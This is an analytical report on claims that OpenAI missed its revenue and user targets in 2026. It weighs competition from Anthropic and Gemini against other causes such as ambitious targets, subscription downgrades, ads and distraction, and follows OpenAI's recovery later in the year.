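Many outlets repeated these claims within a day, but nearly all of them were summarizing the same Wall Street Journal article, so their agreement doesn't make the claims more certain. The shortfall in users is the easiest to check, because OpenAI's own announcements show that ChatGPT still had fewer than one billion weekly users in February. The claims that one billion by December was an official goal and that OpenAI missed its revenue targets depend entirely on the article's unnamed sources.

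### Which revenue targets OpenAI missed

The summaries disagree about whether OpenAI missed monthly, quarterly or annual revenue targets. Reuters and Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026), mention only monthly targets. Durán adds a yearly target for 2025. Sherwood News says this target was for ChatGPT, while City AM's *OpenAI fails to hit growth targets ahead of IPO* reports that OpenAI missed "its annual revenue target", which suggests a target for the whole company.

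Sherwood's version fits better with OpenAI's total revenue for 2025, which beat the company's forecast by $100 million. ChatGPT could have fallen short while the API and other products made up the difference. City AM's version could be right only if OpenAI had an internal target above its forecast, as companies often do.

The Decoder and ProPakistani's *OpenAI Missed Both Revenue and User Targets* (2026) place the miss in the first quarter of 2026 and credit the Journal. The first-quarter date probably came from The Information, which had published its own report. A short item on NeuronFeed, apparently a summary of The Information's article, cites one "person familiar with the matter" as the source for the first-quarter miss. It also mentions an earlier report, which The Decoder credits to The Information, that ChatGPT had missed its user-growth goals.

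If so, two news organizations separately reported weak sales for the same months, which is better evidence than one report and its many summaries, though both may have relied on the same person. The two versions are compatible, since a company that misses several monthly targets between January and March will usually miss its target for the quarter too.

### How large the misses were

None of these accounts gives the size of a revenue miss. Gene Munster, a technology analyst, told Fortune that the Journal had also not made clear whether OpenAI missed its actual projections or more ambitious "stretch" targets (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*).

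OpenAI's revenue target of about $30 billion for 2026 allows a rough estimate. OpenAI ended 2025 with about $20 billion in annualized revenue, or $1.67 billion a month. Suppose it planned to raise monthly revenue by the same amount, *d*, every month of 2026:

12 × $1.67 billion + (1 + 2 + … + 12) × *d* = $30 billion

This gives a monthly increase of about $128 million and first-quarter sales of about $5.8 billion. Actual sales were about $5.7 billion according to TensorFeed, or nearly $6 billion according to the headline of The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*. Sales were therefore roughly in line with a steady climb to $30 billion. OpenAI reported "more than" $20 billion for the end of 2025, so the starting point may have been higher. If it was $21.5 billion, the plan would have required about $6 billion in the first quarter, and OpenAI would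 have been at most about 5 percent short.

So either the misses were small or OpenAI had set monthly targets above what it needed for a steady climb to $30 billion. The lack of growth after February was a worse sign than the quarter's total. On the same steady path, annualized revenue should have reached about $26 billion in April, but it was still around $25 billion.

### What the Journal attributed to rivals

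In Reuters' summary, OpenAI missed the monthly targets "after losing ground to Anthropic in coding and enterprise markets". Bloomberg also uses "after", which suggests that Anthropic's gains caused the misses but doesn't indicate how much of the shortfall they caused. Someone inside OpenAI could identify the misses by comparing the targets with the results, but to know the cause, they would also need to know what the customers it failed to win or keep had done instead. The claim is plausible because OpenAI's sales staff would have known about some contracts that went to Anthropic, but none of the summaries gives the number or value of those contracts.

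The summaries are less consistent about Gemini. Durán, attributing the account to the Journal's sources, writes that OpenAI missed the yearly target after Gemini grew rapidly in late 2025 and took market share. Bloomberg instead mentions Gemini alongside the subscriber defections, which remained a challenge "as Google's Gemini rose in popularity last year". Reuters reports the defections without naming a rival.

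Gemini's surge began at the end of August, too late to affect most of the year. If OpenAI's revenue rose steadily during 2025, about 45 percent of it came in the last four months. If ChatGPT's revenue followed the same pattern and ended the year 5 percent below target, Gemini would have had to reduce it by 11 percent in those four months to cause the whole miss.

In the United States, 11 percent of ChatGPT's subscribers was about 1.5 million people, while Gemini gained about 2 million subscribers there in 2025. For Gemini subscriptions to explain a miss of that size, most of Gemini's new subscribers would have had to be people who would otherwise have paid for ChatGPT. A smaller miss would require fewer such people, and some people could also have stopped paying for ChatGPT because Gemini's free version was good enough.

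Later articles made the connection with rivals stronger or broader than these summaries did:

- Tech Brew's *OpenAI can’t solve this equation* (2026) explained the defections by adding that people had "presumably" left for competitors.
- City AM wrote that the growth of Anthropic and Gemini "undoubtedly contributed" to the missed sales targets, and named Gemini as a rival in coding, where Reuters and Bloomberg name only Anthropic.
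- The Next Web connected the monthly misses of early 2026 with Gemini as well as Anthropic, although Durán connects Gemini with the 2025 target.

Chivers (2026) was more careful in the summary *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue*. Chivers reported that OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic among programmers and businesses and to Google among consumers, but did not say that either loss caused a missed target.

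### Commentators who blamed competition

The Decoder called Gemini's growth and Anthropic's revenue the apparent "main culprits". In a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Bloomberg's Dave Lee argued that OpenAI's troubles were its own and not the AI industry's. In his view, consumers still wanted AI but had more choice, and other companies would gladly buy any computing power OpenAI gave up. City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* made a similar case, describing "a decisive shift in where that demand is going".

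This argument concludes that rivals must be getting the sales OpenAI planned for but didn't make, because demand for AI is strong. But strong demand does not rule out that OpenAI set its targets too high, or that rivals sold products to people who would never have bought OpenAI's.

Lee cited Apptopia's estimate that ChatGPT had 38.3 percent of daily chatbot users in the United States, down from 55.4 percent a year earlier. Because the market was growing quickly, the drop in share is good evidence that rivals were growing faster than ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence that they were reducing its number of users.

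City AM cited ChatGPT's and Gemini's shares of web visits over the year to January 2026, and the Star-Telegram introduced the same figures as "the numbers behind the miss". They are a poor explanation for the revenue misses of early 2026 because they end in January and mostly show Gemini's rise, whereas the Journal's sources blamed Anthropic. Claude had only about 2 percent of web visits at the time. City AM's other figure, Claude Code's $2.5 billion in annualized revenue, is more relevant because it measures sales in the market where OpenAI was reportedly losing ground.

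PitchBook, a research firm that covers private companies, published a note the day after the Journal's report. *OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026) repeats that OpenAI missed monthly targets after losing share to Anthropic, but cites no data on users or customers. It instead compares annualized revenue per employee, which is about $6 million at Anthropic and $5.6 million at OpenAI. Anthropic's lead depends on how it counts cloud sales. Counted after cloud fees, its annualized revenue would be $25 billion instead of $30 billion, or $5 million per employee, which is less than OpenAI's figure.

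Rolfes predicted that the miss "will be forgotten in a quarter" and was more worried about costs. OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone would require $60 billion a year from 2027, more than OpenAI expected to earn that year after paying its partners. Investors had a similar worry. SoftBank, a major OpenAI shareholder, fell almost 10 percent in Tokyo, and Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply OpenAI with computing power, each fell more than 7 percent.

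### The case that the miss was over-read

Munster accepted that the Journal's story was true but called the reaction "over-analyzing". Munster told Fortune that OpenAI was still growing quickly, with revenue "likely doubling year over year", and that AI was at an early stage. Munster's firm, Deepwater Asset Management, owned shares in OpenAI and so had a financial interest in this view.

OpenAI's revenue target for 2026 was nearly $4 billion more than twice its 2025 revenue, so the company could grow very quickly and still miss it.

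Munster and Rolfes also disagreed about how a shortfall would affect OpenAI, though neither cited the terms of any of its computing contracts. Munster said that these contracts depended on OpenAI's growth rate, which would let spending fall if sales disappointed. In that case, a few weak months would mainly delay OpenAI's expansion. Rolfes wrote that the commitments "do not flex downward", which would make Friar's worry well founded, because OpenAI would have to pay regardless of its revenue.

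Munster thought the press had the coding race backwards, and claimed that serious developers were using Codex and "not using Anthropic". Roytburg inferred that OpenAI's weak revenue might date from before Codex improved. Codex was growing fast, but Munster's claim about Anthropic was wrong for businesses in general. In Ramp's data for that month, more companies paid Anthropic than OpenAI.

### OpenAI's reply

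Altman and Friar responded with a joint statement to news organizations that began "This is ridiculous". They said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can" and were working hard on it together every day. OpenAI also called the Journal's report "prime clickbait" and said its businesses were "firing on all cylinders". Its spokesperson, Steve Sharpe, said the consumer business was showing strength in revenue and the enterprise business was "in the best place it has ever been", according to The Next Web. The company described the mood inside OpenAI as "incredibly positive".

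Durán reports that Altman and Friar denied that they disagreed about spending on computing power. Their joint statement did not mention users, revenue or targets. Lee, however, writes in a column that OpenAI called the whole report "ridiculous", which makes the denial sound broader than it was.

The "clickbait" response addressed the whole report without disputing any particular miss. The Next Web argued that none of these statements rebutted the Journal's specific claims. That seems right, because an enterprise business can be in its best position ever, with record sales, and still be behind plan.

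The quoted replies contained no figures. The Next Web added some favorable ones, including nine million paying business users (four times as many as in September) and a forecast of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. These figures show growth, but without the targets, readers can't tell whether OpenAI was growing as fast as it had planned.

Rolfes took the joint statement as evidence that the Journal was right, arguing that healthy companies don't need to declare publicly that their leaders agree. That inference is weak, because two executives who agreed would also have had good reason to deny a false report just before a stock market listing. OpenAI's failure to dispute the targets is somewhat stronger evidence for the report, though private companies often refuse to discuss internal goals.

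In a memo on the day of the Journal's report, Altman acknowledged that OpenAI could look "weird" for "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", according to Sherwood News. He went further later in the year, telling TIME that OpenAI had made "missteps" in its products and in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* quotes him as saying that "we fell behind where we wanted to be" in those areas.

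## Other explanations for the shortfall, and how to weigh them

Altman has admitted to missteps, so OpenAI might have missed its targets even without strong rivals. Saying that competition caused a miss means that OpenAI would have met the target if its rivals had been weaker.

A miss can have more than one cause in this sense. Suppose OpenAI falls $100 million short in a month when rivals cost it $120 million and a late product costs it $110 million. Removing either problem would have closed the gap, so both caused the miss. If each had cost $60 million, removing only one would still have left OpenAI $40 million short.

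When OpenAI set its goals for 2026, it knew that Gemini and Claude were growing, so it presumably allowed for some lost sales. If they grew as expected, competition would be a poor explanation for missing those goals, even if OpenAI would have sold more without these rivals.

Rivals can reduce OpenAI's revenue in three ways. Existing customers can leave or spend less. First-time buyers of AI can choose Claude or Gemini instead. OpenAI may also keep its customers but charge them less than it could without rivals. Receipt panels measure the first loss fairly well. Only surveys and studies of the whole market capture the second. The third is hardest to measure because no one can observe the prices OpenAI would have charged without competition.

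### People who use only rival assistants

Surveys give a rough limit on how much of the shortfall in users the second route can explain. ChatGPT ended 2025 with about 860 million weekly users and needed 16 percent more to reach a billion.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and weighted the answers to match the ages and education of AI users generally. In the previous month, 85.7 percent had used ChatGPT. If the other 14.3 percent had used it too, ChatGPT would have had 17 percent more American users. Closing a 16 percent gap would therefore have required nearly everyone who used only rivals to choose ChatGPT instead.

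Pew's February survey gives a lower limit. According to Search Engine Journal, it found that 49 percent of American adults had used a chatbot at some point. Since 44 percent used ChatGPT, it would have gained only 11 percent more users if the 5 percent who had used only other chatbots had used it too.

Both surveys cover only the United States, and rivals may have kept more people away from ChatGPT elsewhere. The surveys also miss people who still use ChatGPT but skip some weeks because they have another assistant. This group could be large, since 43 percent of Zou's respondents used different assistants for different tasks.

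### Whether new models take customers from old ones

Knowing what share of Claude's customers would switch to OpenAI if Claude were unavailable, which economists call the "diversion ratio", would nearly settle how much business OpenAI lost to Claude's growth. The best way to measure it would be to give a random group of customers access to a new model and withhold it from everyone else, but no one has done this.

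Fradkin instead compared the use of models on OpenRouter before and after three releases, and found that the new models took little usage from other companies' models. The method works only if nothing else changes demand at the same time and the release itself doesn't bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away. One of the releases, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was at first free, with strict usage limits, so it was a poor test of what paying customers would do.

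Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues replaced that study with a larger one, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). They used OpenRouter data up to December 2025 and records of companies' API use on Microsoft's Azure from July 2023 to June 2025. For six releases on OpenRouter, they compared each new model with the five most popular existing ones over the 20 days before and after its release. They also studied two releases on Azure, including GPT-4o.

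| New model | Marketplace | Effect on existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenRouter | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained; rivals barely changed |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | OpenRouter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | OpenRouter | Little or no visible loss |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenRouter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 stopped growing, but with no sudden break |
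| Grok Code Fast 1 | OpenRouter | No change in the trends of the leading models |
| GPT-4o | Azure | The share of companies using the two most popular older models fell steeply |

Grok Code Fast 1 won a very large share of OpenRouter usage within a week, partly because a popular coding app offered it for free. Claude 4 Sonnet's share fell, but its use kept rising on the same trend as before. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* concludes from this research that new models rarely take their demand from other companies' models. It also suggests that switching may be harder for developers than it appears, because older models keep many users even though OpenRouter makes it easy to change. If so, OpenAI could struggle to later win over a company that chose Claude first in early 2026.

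These results are weaker evidence about OpenAI's losses in 2026 than they seem. A 20-day window is too short to catch a large company that tests a new model for months before moving its contract. Azure did not sell Claude during the period, and the only widely used models there were OpenAI's, so the GPT-4o result mostly shows OpenAI replacing its own products. All of these releases also came before Claude Code's rapid growth in early 2026.

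Newer data cover that period but do not measure diversion. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 380 trillion tokens of OpenRouter use by millions of anonymous accounts between January 2024 and April 2026. Seventy percent of the accounts used models from at least two providers. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of companies on Azure used a single model in any given month, and most of the others did over 90 percent of their work with one model. OpenRouter attracts customers who want a choice of models, which explains some of the difference. An account that dropped GPT for Claude in 2025 would also count as using two providers, so the 70 percent includes accounts that switched for good.

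Surveys suggest that companies add model providers more often than they replace them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites a finding that only 11 percent of enterprise teams changed model providers in a year, while 66 percent upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on models nonetheless fell by nearly half between 2023 and 2025.

Market growth can reconcile the two findings. Menlo Ventures estimated that enterprise API spending rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. In a market growing that fast, OpenAI's share could fall by more than half without any decline in its sales. The business evidence therefore fits the second route, in which Anthropic wins new spending, better than the first, in which it takes over existing spending.

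Competition was probably most direct in coding. Claude was the main assistant for 7 percent of the people in Zou's survey, but among those who used AI for coding, it was the main assistant for 33 percent and ChatGPT for 39 percent. A weaker Claude would have helped OpenAI much more in coding than in ordinary chat.

Some people do replace ChatGPT outright. Among 237 users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 14 had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 of them from ChatGPT. The number is tiny, and because ChatGPT was the most widely used assistant in the survey, most people switching to any assistant would have come from it.

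### Whether rivals held prices down

The effect of a price cut on revenue depends on how much more customers buy. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open models and found that a host charging 10 percent less sold about 12 percent more tokens, which leaves revenue almost unchanged. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared different models and found that those priced 10 percent lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more. If OpenAI's customers responded that little to a price cut, and a rival forced OpenAI to cut API prices by 10 percent, its API revenue would fall by about 9.5 percent.

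Neither estimate applies directly to OpenAI. Customers respond strongly to price when the products are identical, and a comparison across models mixes the effects of price and quality.

There is also little sign that rivals forced OpenAI to cut prices before April 2026. Closed models, which include nearly all of OpenAI's, mostly kept their launch prices during 2025, and ChatGPT Plus still cost $20. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that use of closed models kept growing in the 18 months after DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model. The price cuts that Jin reported came in November, too late to explain the shortfall. However, list prices would not show any private discounts OpenAI gave large customers, or any price increases it put off because of Claude.

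### Ambitious targets and a maturing market

OpenAI's goal of a billion weekly users required ChatGPT to quadruple its users in about a year. Growth in early 2025 made that seem possible. Cohen and colleagues report that ChatGPT's app added an average of 1.2 million daily users every day in the first quarter, and up to 5 million a day in late March, when the image generator was new. A plan that assumed more surges like the one in March could have failed even without competition from Google.

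The revenue target is harder to explain this way. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue* that monthly revenue doubled to $1 billion in the first seven months of 2025. If it had kept doubling every seven months, annualized revenue would have been about $20 billion at the end of the year, roughly what OpenAI reported, and nearly $30 billion by the end of April 2026. Revenue for the whole of 2026 would have been about $40 billion. OpenAI's target for the year was $30 billion, so its managers had already assumed that growth would slow considerably. Monthly targets more ambitious than the annual one could still have been based on the earlier pace.

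Growth would also slow if the market were running short of new customers. Cohen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's daily users rose 26.3 percent around the release of the model o1-preview in September 2024, but only 5 percent around GPT-5 in August 2025. They argue that people who still don't use AI assistants are less interested in them and harder to persuade.

Subscription growth may have slowed before user growth did. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Deutsche Bank analysts, using payment data from five large European countries, thought OpenAI "may be struggling to recruit new subscribers". That was before Gemini 3 came out and Claude's surge began, though Google had already released Nano Banana. The five countries had only 15 percent of ChatGPT's users.

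A shortage of people willing to pay $20 is a more plausible explanation than a shortage of potential users. Half of American adults had never used a chatbot, and Apptopia wrote in February that the app market was "flattening a bit" although most people had never tried a chatbot. ChatGPT went on to add hundreds of millions of users during 2026.

Such a shortage would directly hurt ChatGPT's revenue because, as Sacra's *Flat ChatGPT Pricing Caps Revenue* points out, heavy and light users often pay the same price. None of these conditions was a response to rivals.

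### The forecast that Plus would shrink to 9 million subscribers

The day after the Journal's report, The Information published OpenAI's internal forecasts from the start of 2026. OpenAI expected subscribers to the $8 Go plan to increase about 36-fold to 112 million during the year, and subscribers to the $20 Plus plan to fall by 80 percent to about 9 million. It expected tens of millions of people to downgrade and hoped to make up the lost revenue with ads.

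Zitron's *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%* (2026) gives starting figures of 44 million subscribers for Plus and 3 million for Go. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI forecasts $8 ChatGPT Go tier will drive consumer subscribers to 122M* (2026) adds that Go would rise from 7 to 92 percent of paying subscribers. The numbers are consistent, but they all come from The Information's article, so they count as one piece of evidence. They are also part of a forecast, so they do not show that 35 million people left Plus.

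Zitron calculated that OpenAI would lose money on the exchange if every Go subscriber paid $5 a month, roughly the price in countries such as India. The result depends heavily on that price.

| Average monthly price of Go | Revenue from 109 million new Go subscribers | Change after losing 35 million Plus subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $545 million a month | −$155 million |
| $6.42 | $700 million a month | None |
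| $8.00 | $872 million a month | +$172 million |

If half of the new subscribers paid $5 and half paid $8, OpenAI would come out slightly ahead, even before counting ads.

The same forecasts put total revenue for 2026 at $30 billion, so OpenAI's plan already included the expected downgrades. The shift from Plus to Go could cause a miss only if people left Plus faster or joined Go more slowly than OpenAI expected. An American who moves from Plus to Go pays $12 less a month, so 8.3 million unplanned downgrades at that difference would reduce revenue by $100 million a month. So would having 12.5 to 20 million fewer new Go subscribers than planned, depending on the price they paid.

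OpenAI may well have been behind on Go. If it had planned to grow steadily from about 47 million subscribers to 122 million, it would have had about 66 million by the end of March, but it reported only "over 50 million". However, it could have planned for most of the growth to come later, since Go had been available worldwide for only ten weeks. Slow growth in Go could also mean that fewer people than expected had left Plus, which would offset some or all of the lost Go revenue.

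By December OpenAI reported more than 100 million paying users, but that total included businesses, so the number of paying consumers probably fell short of the forecast. OpenAI reportedly pushed Go so it could show ads to more people, and the forecasts don't link that plan to rivals. Free use of Gemini could still have made some people less willing to pay $20.

### Advertising, computing power and side projects

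OpenAI was counting on ads for a growing share of its revenue. EMARKETER's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected ads to provide 36 percent of revenue by 2030. OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026), while its first ad trial was bringing in about $8 million a month.

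If OpenAI had planned for ad revenue to rise by an equal amount each month from February, it would have needed about $76 million in March. The trial would then have left it nearly $70 million short that month, or 3.4 percent of total revenue. But the forecast became public in April, after the trial had begun, so it may already have allowed for a slow start. Ad sales also usually grow gradually as a company signs up advertisers. Part of the delay occurred because Altman postponed the ads during the "code red" over Gemini, so any revenue lost in those weeks should be attributed to competition.

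A shortage of computing power would be an explanation more independent of competition. If OpenAI could not serve more customers, weaker competition would have done little to raise its sales. In March OpenAI argued that more computing power leads to more revenue, but it did not report turning customers away. Use of Codex was growing by more than 70 percent a month, which would have been difficult under a severe shortage. Shortages at other companies were easy to see. Anthropic limited use on every plan, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after releasing its Kimi K3 model. Friar reportedly worried about the opposite problem, that OpenAI would have more computing power than it could pay for.

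OpenAI had also spread its effort over products that it later dropped. The largest was Sora, a video-generation app that cost an estimated $15 million a day to run, according to The Daily Upside. That is about $450 million a month, more than a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. This expense could account for a loss but does not directly explain a revenue miss, and closing Sora saved money but did not by itself increase sales. Sora would have reduced revenue by taking up engineers and computing power that OpenAI could have used for ChatGPT or Codex, but no published figures show how much revenue OpenAI lost this way.

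Distraction and competition are hard to separate as explanations for the shortfall. OpenAI did not start Sora because of Anthropic, but it retreated from such projects at least partly in response to rivals. Claude Code might have grown less if OpenAI had been more focused, and the distraction would have hurt OpenAI less if programmers had had no good alternative.

### How large the losses would have to be

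The size of the revenue misses is unknown, so this example assumes a miss of 5 percent. At $2 billion a month, that would be $100 million, which equals five million $20 subscriptions, or a tenth of ChatGPT's consumer subscribers in March.

The table compares that amount with the losses that panels, campaigners and card data suggest. The rows overlap and should not be added together.

| Possible loss to rivals | Size | Revenue lost per month |
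|---|---|---|
| Extra cancellations by people who also paid for Claude | About 225,000 people | $5 million |
| Cancellations counted by the QuitGPT boycott | 700,000 people | $14 million |
| Business customers who stopped paying by March | 4% of customers | $35 million |
| Upper limit on subscribers moving directly to Claude by mid-May | About 2.3 million people | $50 million |

At most, consumers leaving for Claude could explain half of a 5 percent miss, or most of a 2 or 3 percent miss. The real number of departures is probably well below the upper limit used here.

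Sales that went to Anthropic from the start could have been much larger. The next table shows how much Anthropic's monthly revenue had grown since the end of 2025, and what share of that growth OpenAI would have needed to earn another $100 million. The last column counts only growth beyond a steady climb to $20 billion in annualized revenue by December. That climb was Anthropic's own basic plan and is a reasonable guess at what OpenAI expected.

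| Month | Anthropic's added monthly revenue | Share OpenAI needed | Share needed of unexpected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $0.42 billion | 24% | 38% |
| March 2026 | $0.83 billion | 12% | 17% |
| Early April 2026 | $1.75 billion | 6% | 7% |

Deducting cloud fees at the rate in Anthropic's prospectus would raise each of these shares by about a fifth.

A common starting assumption is that if a product did not exist, its customers would divide among the remaining products according to market share. In 2025 Anthropic had 40 percent of enterprise spending on models and OpenAI had 27 percent, which was 45 percent of the spending that did not go to Anthropic. If customers divided this way, OpenAI would have received the 12 percent it needed in March as long as Anthropic's new customers still spent about a quarter of the same money on AI without Anthropic. In February they would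 have had to spend more than half of it, or over 80 percent if only the unexpected growth counts.

The OpenRouter studies suggest 45 percent is too high, because Claude's users seemed to switch between versions of Claude but seldom to or from other companies' models. Much of the money also paid for a new kind of coding work that companies might not have bought from anyone else. Anthropic's growth could therefore plausibly explain a 5 percent miss in March, but it is a much weaker explanation for a miss of that size in January or February.

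## May to December 2026: recovery and a second shortfall

After April, OpenAI had one more slow quarter, then a very good one, then two months with almost no growth. Gemini and Claude kept growing through the summer, so the very good quarter suggests that strong rivals alone were not enough to hold back OpenAI's sales, and competition may not fully explain its missed targets.

### Revenue from January to September

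In August the Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent from the first quarter to the second. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*, thought investors would be very disappointed because they had hoped to see OpenAI catching up. The third-quarter figures below come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The third column shows the revenue OpenAI needed each quarter to reach $30 billion for the year, assuming steady growth from $1.67 billion a month.

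| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Needed by OpenAI on a steady climb | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5.7 billion | $5.8 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Second | $6.7 billion | $6.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third | $10.0 billion | $8.1 billion | $17.0 billion |

OpenAI was only about 3 percent below the steady path in the second quarter, and 24 percent above it in the third. The second quarter looked poor mainly beside Anthropic's, when revenue rose 144 percent. (Wheatley's "more than 50%" is far too low for a rise from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion.)

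Part of the weakness in the second quarter came from a change in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, not from customers choosing Claude. OpenAI used to receive revenue when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to Azure customers, but that income stopped around April under the changed agreement, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. There is no published figure for the amount. Losing this income would have made OpenAI's revenue appear to grow more slowly than demand for its products.

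By the summer, the dispute over how Anthropic counts cloud sales no longer affected which company was ahead. Deducting 17 percent for fees to cloud providers and other partners would leave Anthropic with $9.6 billion in the second quarter and $14.1 billion in the third, well above OpenAI's revenue in both quarters. Anthropic also had fewer customers. It disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, according to Mediasat, while more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT. Revenue per customer was about four times as high at Anthropic, although a large company may count as one customer there and as thousands of paying users at OpenAI.

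### Usage from May to September

ChatGPT's share of web visits kept falling in the spring, then partly recovered. The table's April and September web figures come from Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable*, and its May web figures come from PPC Land (2026). Both sources use Similarweb's estimates. The shares of monthly users are Sensor Tower's, as reported by The American Bazaar (2026). The last row is an estimate by the firm Graphite, taken from Playtech's *ChatGPT își revine spectaculos și atrage peste 81% din traficul chatboturilor AI* (2026).

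| Measure and date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits, April | 53.7% | 26.7% | Not given |
| Web visits, late May | 52.7% | 27.3% | 8.9% |
| Monthly users, end of May | 46% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web visits, September | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Web and app sessions, July to September | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% |

PPC Land reports that Claude gained 2.9 percentage points in a single month. But PPC Land's own timeline dates the earlier figure of 6.0 percent to March, so the gain took about two months.

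Gemini took most of the share ChatGPT lost on the web. According to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), Claude accounted for only about 7 of the 23 points ChatGPT lost in the year to May. Visits to ChatGPT stayed roughly flat, at 5.7 billion in January and 5.9 billion in September, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026).

App use grew much faster. ChatGPT's monthly app users in the United States rose 87 percent in a year, according to Similarweb data in The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (2026). The increase was 31 percent for Gemini, 349 percent for Claude and 435 percent for Meta's assistant. So Gemini, which gained most on the web, grew more slowly than ChatGPT on American phones. Meta's assistant is hard to compare with the others because many people use it inside WhatsApp, Instagram or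 Facebook. In autumn 2025, Meta reported more than a billion monthly users, according to TVN24.

ChatGPT's share of the market fell below half in Sensor Tower's estimates, although its monthly users reached a record 1.1 billion at the end of May. Claude had 245 million. These numbers match the shares in the table if Sensor Tower divided each assistant's users by the sum for all assistants, about 2.4 billion, which counts a person once for each assistant they use.

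Graphite's 81 percent for ChatGPT is so much higher because it includes app sessions. Graphite estimated 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), about ten times Similarweb's count of web visits. If the two counts are comparable, people opened ChatGPT mostly through the app. Graphite's 5 percent for Gemini seems too low for a product with a billion monthly users, and may leave out sessions that begin from features built into Android. Graphite's trend is probably more reliable than its shares. It shows ChatGPT's sessions rising almost 20 percent to a record after about seven flat months.

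Growth in OpenAI's own count of users also picked up. ChatGPT had a billion weekly users in early August and 1.2 billion by OpenAI's developer conference at the end of September, according to Mesazhi's *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?*. Because both figures are rounded, the true gain could be little more than 100 million. The start of the school year probably helped. In December OpenAI was still reporting "more than 1.2 billion", so growth may have slowed again.

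### GPT-6 and the third quarter

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model at the time, on 3 September. The Journal later reported that users liked it and sales surged. But GPT-6 was on sale for only the last four weeks of the quarter, so it probably doesn't explain all the growth. OpenAI had already told investors in August that sales had been growing faster since it released new models in July. It had also cut the price of one model by 80 percent that month, according to a Goldman Sachs note cited in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). A Bloomberg article published in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), credits the recovery to competitive models, aggressive price cuts and agents that automate work.

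For about a week, the recovery looked larger than it was. At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion. That figure was based on Anthropic's way of counting, which inflated it from $50 billion.

Reports differed on the source of the $70 billion figure. Reuters reported in *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (Business Standard, 2026) that OpenAI itself had indicated the figure to investors. A source told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI.

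OpenAI told investors that it made $10 billion in sales during the quarter, which supports the lower figure. If annualized revenue rose evenly from $29 billion to $50 billion, it averaged $39.5 billion, which would produce $9.9 billion in quarterly sales. A 70 percent rise to $70 billion would have produced about $14 billion.

OpenAI also gained business customers. According to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, 40.6 percent of the businesses in Ramp's index paid OpenAI in September and 43.8 percent paid Anthropic, up from 32.3 and 34.4 percent in April. Part of OpenAI's gain may come from a change in Ramp's method. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) gives OpenAI's share in October 2025 as 40.6 percent, but Ramp originally published 36.8 percent for December 2025, so Ramp has probably revised its older figures upward.

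Many of these businesses paid both companies. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 56.8 percent paid for any AI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8), or at least 70 percent of OpenAI's customers in the index.

### What the recovery says about competition

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50 percent in a quarter when Anthropic's grew by 47 percent. Strong rivals alone therefore can't explain OpenAI's weak sales in the spring.

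But the quarterly totals overstate Anthropic's strength in those months. Its annualized revenue was already about $65 billion in July, and third-quarter sales of $17 billion equal an annualized average of $68 billion. Anthropic had achieved most of that 47 percent growth by July and grew little afterward. OpenAI recovered just as its main business rival slowed, as one would expect if the two were competing for the same money.

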